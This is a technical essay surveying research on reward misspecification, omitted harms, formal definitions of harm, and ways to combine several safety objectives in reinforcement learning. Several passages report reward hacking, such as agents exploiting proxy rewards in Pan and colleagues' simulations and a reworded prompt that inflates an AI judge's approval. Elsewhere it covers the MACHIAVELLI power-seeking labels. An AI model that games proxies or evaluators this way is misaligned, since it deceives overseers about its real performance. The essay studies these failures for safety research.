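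Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two agents that don't know what people want. The first follows a random policy and also knows nothing about the world. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for instance, would probably fall over and lie there. The best expected result from a random policy is the "contemporary value", which is useless but mostly harmless. The second agent is very capable but maximises a random reward. It is much more dangerous, because it may rearrange the world to suit a goal that has nothing to do with people. The best expected result from maximising a random reward is the "primordial value". Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between the two values and count any performance below it as catastrophic.

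This seems a good way to think about omitted harms. A reward with no privacy term makes the robot indifferent to privacy, whereas a malicious robot would seek out privacy violations even when it gained nothing from them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, develop the idea with a slightly different pair of reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a very simple course of events that is unrelated to human preferences. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

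$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}.$$

In their small grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is at least half-catastrophic. They also imagine a designer with a phobia of spiders who has spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. Filling the game world with random blocks would destroy the city, which is catastrophic, but it almost certainly wouldn't produce a city of giant spiders, which a malicious agent might build.

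### The bound and a worked case

The bound in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* applies to an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Let $p$ be the safety threshold. Let $q$ be a baseline term, equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result behind it. Let $\alpha$ be the attainability, which is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If the agent's expected performance is at least $p$, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

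$$I \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\, p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q} \,\right]$$

The expression in brackets is roughly the information needed to raise the rate of good outcomes from $q$ to $p$. The factor $1/\alpha$ is there because the agent may be unable to reach one good outcome, and the proxy then has to pick out another.

A simplified case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose every outcome has one of a million labels, and in any given world the agent can reach only the outcomes with one label, which the designers don't know in advance. The agent will choose the reachable outcome with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in most of the million groups. The designers need separate information about each group, because knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help identify the safe ones in another.

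Take a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The expression in brackets is then

$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is about the size of a short novel in plain text. Although the bound is only a minimum, and measures information about what people want rather than the size of a file, 291 kilobytes is not a prohibitive amount.

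The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer or attainability is far lower. Attainability matters more. If it falls to one in a trillion, the minimum rises to 291 gigabytes. If attainability stays at one in a million and the baseline term falls to one in a trillion, the minimum rises only to about 2.4 megabytes, because it depends on the logarithm of the baseline term.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the actual numbers are enormous. For the coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs, and they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes. They multiply this by the millions or billions of outcomes that a sufficient contingency plan might need. But describing an outcome in full can take far more information than picking out a safe one. If half of all possible logs were safe, a single bit could identify a safe log, however long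 it was. For the bracketed expression to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about one in $2^{16 \text{ trillion}}$. The Minecraft example suggests that good arrangements of a complex world may be extremely rare among random ones, but the estimate depends on how rare they are, which Marklund and colleagues don't measure.

### Whether outcomes really have nothing in common

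The bound also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, a robot that learned that people dislike a broken fence at number 12 could infer nothing about a broken fence at number 14. In reality, similar harms have related rewards, so a single penalty for property damage can cover a vast number of outcomes. This is the main reason for using harm dimensions.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version that allows some generalisation. They divide the outcomes into cells, where every outcome in a cell has the same true reward, the rewards of different cells are independent, and the agent knows the boundaries. The formula stays the same, except that $\alpha$ is now the attainability of a whole cell. They argue that this may not help much, because if the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a cell are equally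 attainable, the cell is no easier to reach than any one of its outcomes.

I don't find this argument convincing for broad categories of harm. It implies that in any given world the robot can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them. The robot can nearly always find some way to leave the fences intact, even though it can't make its day match one exact log. If a cell is almost always attainable, $\alpha$ is close to 1, and the minimum in the worked case falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits.

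This low minimum doesn't prove that a few bits would be enough, because the true requirement could be much higher. It also gives little reassurance about omitted harms, because the second version assumes that the agent starts with a correct division of outcomes into cells of equal value. A designer who hasn't thought of privacy will put two deliveries in the same cell if they caused the same injuries and property damage, even if the robot read private messages during one of them. Generalisation reduces the number of bits needed to specify the listed harms, but it doesn't help with a harm the designer left out.

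The bound also requires that people's preferences be independent of what the agent can attain. This is doubtful too, because people's desires partly reflect the world they live in. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives the example of oxygen, which people need because they evolved on a planet that had it. The result also applies only to agents that actually maximise a consequentialist objective. Many AI systems stop training early and then run with fixed parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. They also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly.

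### Experiments with more capable agents

Pan and colleagues published the best-known early experiments on this subject in 2022. They used the traffic and pandemic simulations mentioned earlier, a simulation of blood-glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, how finely the agent could adjust its actions and the amount of noise in its observations. They then compared the proxy reward with the true reward as capability increased.

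"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) tested nine proxy rewards covering three types of misspecification. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those cases the agents' behaviour changed suddenly. In the highway simulation, for example, agents with smaller networks let the car merge as the designers intended, while agents with larger networks left it waiting on the ramp. Tests on the smaller agents would have given little warning of this.

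These results show that stronger optimisation can turn an apparently harmless reward into a harmful one, but not how often this happens when a harm is missing. One pandemic proxy did leave out a harm, political cost, but most of the nine proxies had other kinds of fault. The true reward fell for five of the nine, but Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, so this is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The agents were also small networks in simulators, far less capable than current AI systems, so the experiments are better evidence that sudden drops are possible than of where to expect them now.

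Later work, such as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), still uses the classification's three types of misspecification. That paper proposes training agents against a set of plausible proxies, but it doesn't replicate the original experiments. The closest parallel in language models comes from work on learned rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a high proxy reward accompanies real quality early in training. Later the model produces outputs unlike the ones used to build the proxy, and the score starts to reflect superficial features. This is the same rise and fall as in the recommendation example, where true utility went from 16 to 20 and then to 14.14.

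Some imperfect proxies don't lead to this pattern. Wahi cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting outputs with an imperfect score. As optimisation gets stronger, true reward may improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions. Wahi's example of a harmless error is a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged.

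Wahi also argues that an agent's distance from its starting behaviour is a poor guide to how badly it will exploit a reward. An agent may change a great deal in ways that the proxy scores correctly, or exploit a flaw after only a small change. In an example from Wahi's earlier work, changing a prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for a system's reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

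### Reward errors that are harmless or helpful

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, take the argument further and show that some reward errors make training better. They study policy gradient methods, which adjust a model gradually so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely. These methods are standard in the training of language models. In the simplest version of their setting, each output $y$ has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and raising the logit makes the output more likely. During training the logit changes at the rate

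$$\pi(y)\,[\,r(y) - V\,],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the output, $r(y)$ is its proxy reward and $V$ is the model's current average reward. An output that is already common therefore gains ground much faster than a rare one with a similar reward.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 percent, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The logit of the mediocre output rises at a rate of 0.372, and that of the best output at 0.014, about 26 times slower. The mediocre output soon becomes dominant and can stay so for a long time. If the proxy mistakenly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, its logit falls slightly and the best output becomes dominant without this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this mistake can be arbitrarily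 large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

They also identify two kinds of error that usually do little harm. One is giving an output a wrong reward that is below the model's average reward at the start of training, since that output generally doesn't become more likely. The other is giving a wrong reward to an output the model almost never produces. By contrast, a bad output with a higher proxy reward than the best output can lead to reward hacking. A bad output with a moderately high proxy reward can also do damage, because training may get stuck on it for the same reason it gets stuck on a mediocre output.

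Leaving a harm out of the reward function is usually a harmful error. It gives harmful outputs too high a reward, whereas the helpful error in Shang and colleagues' theorem gives an output too low a reward. Helpful errors are therefore more likely to come from penalties that are too strict than from missing penalties. An omission could still help if it raised the score of the best output, for instance because the best plan does a small amount of the unlisted harm, but designers can hardly count on that.

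The theory does bear on how a reward should combine several listed requirements. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts with two extra constraints, such as that the response must start with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied. The other gave a full point for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with the half-point reward but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where only the half-point reward worked. A sum of separate penalties also gives partial credit, so a model could get stuck after learning to avoid only the easiest harm.

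Their proofs cover a simple type of model with a single prompt and exact calculations of how to improve. The experiments suggest the ideas also apply to real language models, but they don't provide a reliable way to judge rewards. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked how well various accuracy measures predicted the improvement. A measure that ignored errors likely to be harmless usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The "true" reward in this test was another reward model.

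For omitted harms, the most relevant of these results is the one about rare outputs. If the robot almost never reads private messages at the start, a missing privacy penalty may have no noticeable effect on training. But this protection weakens as training continues. Shang and colleagues guarantee that an error on a rare set of outputs $\mathcal{Z}$ changes the final policy by at most $\epsilon$ if the initial probability of the set satisfies

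$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z}) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10 B^2 T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the largest error, $B$ depends on how the model represents its outputs and $T$ is the length of training. If $B$ is 1, each extra unit of training time makes the permitted probability about 22,000 times smaller. The formula gives a sufficient condition, so the robot may remain safe for longer than it guarantees. But a shortcut that is too rare to matter in a short training run could still take over in a longer one.

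## Turning a harm into a number

In the earlier examples, the amount of each harm, $H_i$, was a known number. In practice someone has to decide how to measure it, and a poor measure can leave a listed harm unpenalised.

### Worse than what?

Harm usually means that someone ends up worse off, so a measure of harm needs a baseline. Suppose the delivery robot is carrying medicine to a customer whose health is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Her health will fall to 2 without the medicine and rise to 8 if the robot drives straight to her. The robot makes several other deliveries first, and her health ends up at 5.

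| Baseline | Her health at the baseline | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delivery | 6 | 1 |
| If the robot had done nothing | 2 | 0 |
| If the robot had driven straight there | 8 | 3 |

The detour cost her 3 points of health. If the baseline is doing nothing, the robot pays no penalty for this, or for any delay that leaves her health at 2 or more. If the baseline is her health beforehand, the robot pays for part of the loss, but it would also lose points when a customer's health declined for reasons that had nothing to do with it. Comparing with the direct route captures the whole loss, but only because someone decided that driving straight there is what the robot should normally do. (General penalties on side effects need a baseline too.)

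### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action, which need not be inaction. They start from the counterfactual comparative account, which they call the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy. Under this definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it.

We can work out what would have happened using a structural causal model, a set of variables that each have a function fixing their value from their direct causes and a random noise term. The noise stands for whatever the model doesn't describe, such as a patient's genes. After seeing how a patient fared, we can infer which noise values are likely, replace the treatment with the default, and run the functions again with the same noise to predict how that patient would have fared.

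When there are finitely many outcomes, the harm done by action $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$ is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ is an outcome it might have led to, and $U$ is the person's utility. The maximum keeps only the cases where the default would have been better for her. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default.

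An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and his co-authors make it more cautious by subtracting the harm again:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

$\lambda$ is the agent's harm aversion. If $\lambda$ is 2, the agent needs 3 units of benefit to make up for each unit of harm.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The main example from Richens and colleagues is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The recovery rate is 80 percent for both, but the researchers say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

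In the causal model, three independent facts about a patient determine the result. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 was both resistant and not robust, so would have died without treatment. But half of the patients who die after treatment 2 were robust and would have recovered without it.

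| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 0% | 10% |

If recovery is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the degree of harm aversion. Treatment 1 therefore scores higher for any positive $\lambda$.

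The figure of 10 percent depends on the causal model. A trial can't measure it directly, because each patient gets only one treatment and nobody sees what would have happened under the other. From the recovery rates alone, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent for either treatment. For instance, if the allergy occurred only in patients who were going to die anyway, treatment 2 would harm nobody. Richens and his co-authors suggest using the upper limit when the causal model is unknown. This is cautious, but here it gives both treatments a harm of 20 percent, so the measure no longer distinguishes them.

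### Why a larger penalty on some deaths is not enough

In this example, a larger penalty on deaths after treatment 2 than on deaths after treatment 1 would work in place of the causal model. But Richens and colleagues prove that no fix of this kind works in every environment.

In "Counterfactual Harm", Richens, Beard and Thompson call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome that actually occurred. They say all standard machine learning algorithms use factual objectives. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that, for any factual objective, the link between actions and outcomes could change so that maximising the objective leads to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent is retrained in the changed environment. The theorem requires a default action and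 at least two others, none of which has a worst outcome better than another's best.

We can illustrate the proof with two hospitals. In both, 50 percent of patients recover without treatment, and 80 percent recover with either treatment A or treatment B. The hospitals differ only in which patients die.

| Share of patients harmed | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 0% | 10% |
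| Second hospital | 20% | 10% |

Two hospitals have outcome records that look the same. In the first, everyone who dies after treatment A would have died anyway. In the second, everyone who dies after treatment A would have recovered untreated. Because the records match, a factual objective must give each treatment the same score in both hospitals. An agent that prefers A does needless harm in the second hospital, and one that prefers B does needless harm in the first.

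Richens and his co-authors conclude that agents with factual objectives are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain shifts. This is correct on their definitions, but it sounds more alarming than it is because the theorem shows that such a shift exists without estimating how likely one is. The proof also requires the agent to choose between options other than the default. An agent that always took the default action would never be strictly harmful, because the default does zero harm by definition.

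They prove a similar result for agents that maximise the patient's own expected utility, but for these agents a strictly harmful action can at most tie for the highest expected utility. If the less harmful action had higher expected utility, the agent would choose it. The result therefore shows that such an agent is indifferent to harm, and a small extra reason could lead it to choose either action.

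An agent that maximises expected $V$ never takes a strictly harmful action, provided its causal model is correct. But it can't work out which hospital it is in from outcome records alone. Like the designers of a special penalty, it needs further evidence or assumptions about why patients die.

### Harm aversion in two worked cases

Penalising variance is a common way to make an agent cautious, and Richens and colleagues show how it differs from penalising harm. In their example, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, cancel it and give her back the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned.

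The trade can't leave her worse off, but an assistant that penalises variance never chooses it, however strong the penalty. Resizing or cancelling the investment always scores higher on that assistant's objective, because the assistant treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade if $\lambda$ is above about 12. With a smaller $\lambda$, it multiplies her investment by 20, so even a good measure of harm needs a large enough weight.

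The second case uses a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect on symptoms is 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near 19.3 mg, a little more benefit comes with a lot more harm, so a lower dose can cut expected harm by 90 percent while losing only 2 percent of the drug's effect.

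Here, harm means that a patient's symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug. The utility function includes only symptoms, so the calculation leaves out side effects that the symptom score doesn't capture. More generally, the definition compares two values of $U$, so $h$ leaves out any harm that $U$ leaves out. If $U$ contains nothing about privacy, a robot that reads a customer's messages does zero harm by this measure, even if the causal model perfectly predicts that it will read them.

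### When someone else would have done the damage

Suppose two delivery robots are heading for the same garden fence. The first smashes through it, and the second drives through the gap. If the first had gone around, the second would have broken the fence a moment later. If we measure harm by comparing each robot's action with a default of going around, the first did no harm, because the owner would have lost the fence anyway. The second did no harm either, because the fence was already broken. Neither robot receives a penalty, even though the reward function lists property damage and weights it correctly.

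Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem. Richens and colleagues address it by letting the person asking about harm choose which causal paths count. To find the direct harm done by the first robot, we ignore its effect on the second. We hold fixed that the second robot broke nothing and ask what would have happened if the first had gone around the fence. The fence would still be standing, so the first robot receives the full penalty for breaking it.

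The causal model doesn't determine when to ignore a path, so someone still has to decide. Richens and his co-authors give two examples with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The researchers think Alice intuitively harms Bob by robbing him but doesn't harm him overall by shooting him, so they use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. People can make such judgments one case at a time, but the designers of a reward function have to choose a rule before they know which cases will come up.

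### A default level of well-being

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom. They use one definition of causation for every case, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a path for each one. Roughly, an action caused an outcome if a different action would have led to a different outcome, possibly with some other facts held as they actually were. By this definition, the first robot caused the broken fence, because we may hold fixed the fact that the second robot didn't break it.

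They also replace the default action with a default utility $d$, the level of well-being treated as standard for the situation. An action harms someone if she ends up below $d$ and if choosing that action instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. A waiter in the United States normally receives a tip, so a customer who leaves nothing harms him. In a country where nobody expects tips, the default is lower and leaving nothing does no harm.

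The best argument for a default utility is a case in which the normal action goes wrong. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the disease. If prescribing that drug is the default action, the measured harm is zero, because the doctor took the default. A default utility of reasonable health avoids this. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, so anyone asking about the drug's harm should compare it with no treatment. That works for someone asking about the drug, but a penalty already built with the standard drug as its default would leave the reaction unpenalised.

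To measure how much harm an action does, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use

$$\max\{0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\},$$

where $o$ is the actual outcome and $o'$ is an outcome that an alternative would have produced, possibly with some facts held fixed. They take the largest value over all the alternatives that satisfy the causal condition. The minimum means that nobody has to achieve the impossible. If the usual tip is $20 but Alice has only $5 with her, she does no harm by leaving $5.

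### Where the two accounts disagree

For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at recovery and consider every available alternative. Treatment 2 causes all the deaths that follow it, so it harms 20 percent of patients. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die after it but would have survived treatment 2, who make up $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16$ percent of all patients. They don't give a figure for leaving patients untreated, but the same method yields 46 percent, because 92 percent of the patients who die untreated would have survived at least one of the treatments.

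| Share of patients harmed | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, default of no treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues, default utility of recovery | 46% | 16% | 20% |

Treatment 1 is better than treatment 2 on both accounts, but the accounts differ on doing nothing. Beckers and his co-authors object that with a default of no treatment, a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody, and so would do better than one who used treatment 2. This is a serious objection to an agent that only minimises harm, but a weaker one to the objective $U - \lambda h$, which also counts recoveries. Under that objective, leaving patients untreated scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so treatment 2 is better when $\lambda$ is below 3.

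Richens and colleagues reply that the 16 percent figure compares each patient's result with the result of the best treatment for that patient, which a doctor usually can't know in advance. They also argue that Beckers and his co-authors' definition classifies some harmless decisions as harmful. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so by that definition the officer harmed him.

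The definition can also miss harms that someone else repairs. If the robot breaks a fence and a neighbour fixes it, the owner is back at her default utility. The robot receives no penalty for the damage, although the neighbour has lost an afternoon. A designer could raise the default or count the neighbour's loss separately, but would have to foresee the problem.

Computing harm by this definition is also hard in general and probably takes time exponential in the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough that this won't matter. Richens and his co-authors doubt this because even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses, too many to check one by one.

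For a designer, the choice of default may matter more than the choice between the two accounts. Beckers and his co-authors describe a patient who can stay on medication, which keeps her stable at a utility of 0.5, or have surgery, which will probably cure her but might kill her. If the default is full health, the surgery has the lower expected harm when the risk is small. If the default is her present condition, the medication does no harm, so it has the lower expected harm however small the risk of surgery. A default that follows people's expectations could also change over time. If customers came to expect robots to read their messages, reading them might no longer count as a harm.

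The list of alternatives also matters, because omitting one can make a harm look like the lesser evil. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, is injured. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob argues that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle unhurt. Beckers and colleagues use a category called "strict harm", which excludes actions that prevented something worse. The car strictly harmed Bob only if the model includes the option of alerting him and his claim about steering is true.

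### From one person to many

The simplest way to score an action that affects many people is to add up the harm to each of them. Beckers and colleagues point out that the total doesn't show who is harmed. If a policy does one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, the total is 1,000 whether those people are chosen at random or all belong to one poor minority. They suggest adding a fixed penalty whenever the average harm within an identified group exceeds the average for everyone by more than some margin. But the designers must list the groups in advance, so any group they omit gets no extra protection.

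Uncertain harms raise a similar problem. Suppose a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80 percent of the limit. Beckers and his co-authors set the utility of a fatal crash at −1,000,000 and the loss from a slower trip at 0.1. Driving slower then prevents an expected loss of about 0.5, five times the loss from the slower trip. Most people would still choose the faster car, a preference Beckers and his co-authors can reproduce by treating the tiny probabilities as zero.

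That may describe how people think about driving, but it would be a dangerous rule for a reward function. Death would still be on the list of harms with an enormous weight, but it would not affect the car's choices on any ordinary trip. Beckers and his co-authors accept that policy-makers have to weigh how people react to small risks against how they should react. They also note that people sometimes give small risks too much weight, as when many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and more died as a result.

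### Labelling harms in text games

Causal models are hard to build for open-ended situations, so another approach is to have people label harmful actions directly. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of text-based games, does this for several harms. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), each scenario has labels for the game points and achievements an action earns, and separate labels for power-seeking, disutility (a loss of well-being) and ethical violations. Researchers can therefore compare an agent's success in the game with each kind of harm it causes.

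The benchmark defines thirteen types of ethical violation. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, which studies ways to steer an agent's behaviour after training, uses the ten most frequent: deception, physical harm, non-physical harm, intending harm, manipulation, unfairness, stealing, killing, spying and trespassing. Its reference labels combine the judgments of several experts.

An ethical violation in this scheme is an action that breaks a predefined rule, so the label needs no baseline. A robot that smashes a fence has broken the rule against damaging property, whatever a second robot would have done. This avoids the pre-emption problem, but the label misses some harms that a baseline would reveal. The robot that delivered medicine late didn't steal, lie or trespass, but its customer still lost 3 points of health. In a simple count of violations, stealing an apple also counts as much as stealing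 someone's life savings.

Power-seeking has a graded score. For each playthrough, the benchmark adds up the agent's power at every step in four units, which are watts (for physical power), money, well-being and influence, and then averages the totals over $k$ playthroughs:

$$\text{Power}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(E_{\text{watts}} + E_{\text{money}} + E_{\text{wellb.}} + E_{\text{infl.}}\right)$$

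The four terms have equal weight, so the total can't show whether an agent grew rich or gained influence over others.

Using only the ten most frequent violations makes sense for an experiment, because rare labels provide few examples to learn from or test on. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* also selects the ten test games, out of 30, that best cover the labelled violations. But a penalty built from only the ten violation types would give the other three a weight of zero, even though experts had already defined them.

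## Combining several harms into one decision

Even when designers have measured every listed harm well, different rules for combining the scores can pick very different plans from the same list.

### What weighted sums can't select

A weighted sum gives each harm a fixed weight, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite amount of harm. If an injury subtracts 1,000 points and each parcel delivered adds 1, a plan that injures one person but delivers 1,001 more parcels scores higher than a plan that injures no one. Increasing the penalty for injury raises the number of extra parcels needed, but no finite penalty rules out this result.

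Weighted sums also rule out some compromises. Suppose a robot has three policies, each scored separately for task value and safety.

| Policy | Task value | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Idle | 0 | 10 |

None of the three policies is better than another in every respect. Under the usual test, given in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one policy Pareto-dominates another if its expected return is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. All three policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available policy dominates them.

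If safety has a weight of $w$ and task value has a weight of $1-w$, the reckless policy scores $10(1-w)$, the idle policy scores $10w$, and the balanced policy always scores 4. When $w$ is 0.5, both extremes score 5, and any other weight raises one of them above 5, so the balanced policy never wins. A designer who gradually raises the safety weight will see the robot jump from reckless to idle, and may wrongly conclude that no balanced policy exists.

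Hayes and colleagues use the term "convex hull" for the set of policies that some weighted sum can select. On a graph of the two scores, the balanced policy lies below the straight line between the two extreme policies, so it isn't in the hull.

A robot that tosses a coin before each run, and is reckless on heads and idle on tails, averages (5, 5). That beats the balanced policy on both scores, so the balanced policy is no longer Pareto-optimal if we allow random choices and compare averages. But no single run scores (5, 5), because half the runs have a safety score of 0 and the other half accomplish nothing. A pedestrian injured in a reckless run also gains nothing from the idle runs.

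### Safety first, up to a threshold

Thresholded lexicographic ordering puts safety ahead of the task, but only up to a set level of safety. The designers choose a threshold $T$ and lower every safety score above $T$ to $T$. The robot keeps only the policies with the highest capped score, then picks the one with the most task value.

With a threshold of 4, the reckless, balanced and idle policies have capped safety scores of 0, 4 and 4. This eliminates the reckless policy, and the balanced policy then beats the idle one on task value. With a threshold of 5, the capped scores are 0, 4 and 5, so only the idle policy is left. The method can find a compromise that no weighted sum can, but designers need to know roughly how much safety the robot can achieve before they set the threshold.

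Choosing between policies at random causes a problem here too if the threshold applies to average scores. A robot that is reckless in 60 percent of runs and idle in the rest averages 6 for task value and 4 for safety. This meets the safety threshold of 4 with more task value than the balanced policy, so the rule selects it, even though most of its runs score zero for safety.

The remedy is to apply the rule to each run before averaging. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the list of total scores for one run and $u$ is the rule that combines them, the two possibilities are

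$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})].$$

The left side applies the rule to averages across runs, so good runs can make up for bad ones, while the right side applies it to each run separately. The two sides are always equal for a weighted sum, so a weighted sum gives a steady policy and an erratic one the same score if their averages match.

### A budget for every run

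In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested this difference in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. In one task, killing a harmless creature such as a cow counts as a violation. Cows are easy food, and without a penalty, an agent killed at least one harmless creature in 95 percent of its runs.

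Their per-run rule is a smoothed version of a threshold. If $R$ is the game score, $v$ the number of violations and $k$ the number the designers tolerate, a run is worth

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v,$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With a budget of one violation, a run with a game score of 34 is worth about 32.9 after one killing and −1.9 after two. The second killing wipes out nearly all credit for the run, and success in other runs can't restore it.

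Singh and colleagues compared this agent with one trained on a weighted sum and one trained to keep its average number of violations under a limit.

| Training rule | Average game score | Runs with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each run | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

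The comparison between the per-run budget and the weighted sum may be unfair to the weighted sum, although Singh and colleagues think it favours the weighted sum because that agent has a slightly higher game score. The weighted-sum agent committed violations at nearly twice the rate of the other two, so its bad runs may partly reflect a lighter penalty, not just how it spread violations across runs. The comparison with the average limit is fairer, since those two agents had almost the same score and rate of violations. The per-run budget still did better there, but by a small margin.

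The gap was wider in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. The agent with a per-run budget committed more than one violation in 10 percent of runs, compared with 55 percent for the agent with a limit on the average. These results come from one game and three training runs per method, and one training run for the wood task collapsed. The per-run budget also still permits some harm, and in the first task about half of the runs under it included a killing.

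The team also tried fitting the rule to examples instead of writing it down. They used their stated principle to compare past runs and trained a small network to reproduce those comparisons. For a task about striking distant enemies, no example run contained more than one violation. At high game scores, the fitted rule ranked runs with three violations above runs with one. A rule fitted to data can be badly wrong about amounts of harm that the data doesn't include, even when that kind of harm is on the list.

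### Strict priority

If we remove the threshold, safety always comes first, and task value only breaks ties. This is strict lexicographic ordering, named after the way a dictionary compares words letter by letter. Under this ordering, the robot chooses the idle policy from our three, and would still choose it if it found another policy with a task value of 9 and a safety score of 9.99.

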